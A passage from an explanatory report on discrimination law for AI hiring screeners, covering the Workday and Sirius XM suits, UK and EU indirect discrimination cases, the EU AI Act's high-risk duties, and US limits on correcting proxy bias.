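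A second ruling, in June, is more relevant to proxies. GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* reports that the judge let a disability claim proceed on the theory that features such as employment gaps act as proxies. The age claims also remained, while some race claims, including those involving Asian American applicants, failed on procedural grounds. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge also kept the California-law claims because Workday's headquarters are in the state. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling is not evidence that Workday's tools penalise employment gaps.

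The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability, and asked the judge to break up the age collective of more than 15,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

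If Workday is right about this, results from one employer may reveal little about another, which is also a reason to audit each employer's settings separately. The plaintiffs' case depends on treating the use of Workday's AI recommendations as one common policy, and in 2025 the judge found that they had sufficiently alleged this. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports a class-action hearing in March 2027, and Mills dates the hearing on the age collective to 9 March.

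### Harper v. Sirius XM

The complaint in *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, a federal case in Michigan, comes closer to alleging a school preference. Arshon Harper, who is Black and works in IT, applied for about 150 jobs at the broadcaster. National Law Review reports that Harper claims to have been rejected for all but one, while Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* reports the claim as all of them.

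Sirius XM used a system from iCIMS, a recruitment software vendor. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Harper alleges that the system scored applicants on proxies for race, including educational institutions, home ZIP codes and employment history. Harper also alleges that historical hiring data carried past bias into the scores.

These are allegations, and there seems to be no reported ruling on whether they are true. To win on disparate impact, Harper would need evidence of a racial gap among Sirius XM's applicants, and evidence that the system caused it. Swap tests on the system, with the settings Sirius XM used, would be much stronger evidence than a list of plausible proxies.

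### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers any "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Applying one is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The same test applies to university admissions.

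British applicants don't have to identify the proxy. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), officials had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference, but had to show that the test had put each of them at that disadvantage. A rejected applicant could therefore challenge a screener's scores without knowing whether schools, wording or something else produced the gap.

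In England, a claimant challenging a preference for privately educated applicants may struggle to identify a group it disadvantages, given the share of minority ethnic pupils in private schools. A claim might still succeed for a narrower group, such as Black Caribbean applicants, but it would have to rely on the employer's own applicant data rather than national statistics.

If preferring private schools disadvantages a group, the employer has to justify the preference. Recruiting capable analysts is a legitimate aim. A tribunal would then consider whether the preference helps to achieve it, whether a less harmful method would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the group. Saving money isn't a sufficient aim by itself, so it would be a weak defence to argue that school names are quick to read. HEFCE's finding that state-school students did as well as or better than private-school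 students with the same A-level grades would also count against the employer. The employer has to prove that its method is proportionate, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that an alternative works, as they would at the third step of the American test.

EU law uses nearly the same test. Its directives on employment discrimination by race, sex, and other characteristics require the means to be "appropriate and necessary", and member states apply the directives through national law. The race directive also covers education.

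The defence generally doesn't extend to direct discrimination, except for age discrimination in Britain, so a case can depend on whether a screener rewards a feature or uses it to infer an applicant's group. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. The House of Lords treated pension age as an exact proxy for sex and found direct discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. Private schooling isn't an exact proxy for any protected group, so rewarding it would normally be indirect discrimination. If a screener infers from a school that an applicant is Black and lowers the score for that reason, that looks much more like direct discrimination. British tribunals don't appear to have ruled on a language model that does this.

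The EU's Court of Justice considered location as a proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company put meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. The Court left it to the Bulgarian court to decide whether this was direct or indirect discrimination. It also held that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could bring a claim because she had suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

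Section 19A of the Equality Act, in force since January 2024, sets a similar rule in Britain. It slightly narrows the gap in protection for social class. A white applicant from a state school can't sue for class discrimination, but could in principle sue if the preference disadvantaged, say, Black Caribbean applicants and put the white applicant at substantively the same disadvantage. The applicant has no claim if the preference doesn't put any protected group at a disadvantage.

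The EU's employment directives don't cover class either. France's labour code goes further, forbidding discrimination based on place of residence or on economic vulnerability that the employer knows about or can see. The residence ground would directly cover a postcode penalty, but a state-school education isn't clear evidence of economic vulnerability.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the screener itself, in addition to the employer's decisions. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, along with systems that decide admission to educational institutions. The obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July.

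From December 2027, a provider of a high-risk system will have to examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Employers will have to keep the system's logs, tell applicants that they are using it and assign competent people to oversee it. Public universities will also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

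These duties could lead a provider to discover that its screener favors certain schools, but the Act doesn't require swap tests on particular features or set a maximum gap between groups. If a provider finds a gap, the equality directives determine whether it is unlawful. The delay doesn't suspend those directives, so an employer in the EU can already face an indirect discrimination claim over a screener.

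The amendments also broaden the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, according to Orrick. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and disability, so this may help auditors, who need that data to measure selection rates by ethnicity or disability. The processing must still meet strict conditions.

### Correcting a proxy without discriminating

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that finds a gap between such groups therefore cannot lawfully close it by adding points for the disadvantaged group or lowering that group's cutoff. In the invented pool, lowering group B's cutoff until both groups passed at 32% would raise the impact ratio to 1 but expose the employer to a new claim from members of group A.

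Discarding results can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others, partly because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the city. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it takes such a race-conscious action. A low impact ratio alone isn't enough, since the employer might have a good defence at the second or third step.

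Some employers once had a further defence if they relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines. The agency has rescinded those guidelines, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use that defence.

It is safer to remove the screener's preference for private schools for all applicants. *Ricci* allows employers to consider how to make a selection method fair to all groups before they use it, so an employer should test the screener before it rejects anyone. But the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts haven't generally gone that far. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which reserved places for top pupils from each middle school, discriminated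 against Asian American applicants. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

An employer therefore has a stronger position if it can show that it removed the school because private schooling didn't predict job performance, and not only because removing it narrowed a racial gap. The audit report should include the evidence on job-relevance alongside the impact ratios. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to test for disparate impact. Stopping that testing would be risky, because private plaintiffs can still sue, and a California employer would have no testing to cite in its defence.

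British employers have slightly more freedom. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets them favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate from outside it, if doing so is proportionate. They can't have a policy of favouring that group automatically, so a screener that added points by race would be unlawful. Adding points for state schooling avoids this problem because school type isn't a protected characteristic. But the employer would have to justify that preference too if it put minority ethnic applicants in the employer's pool at a disadvantage.
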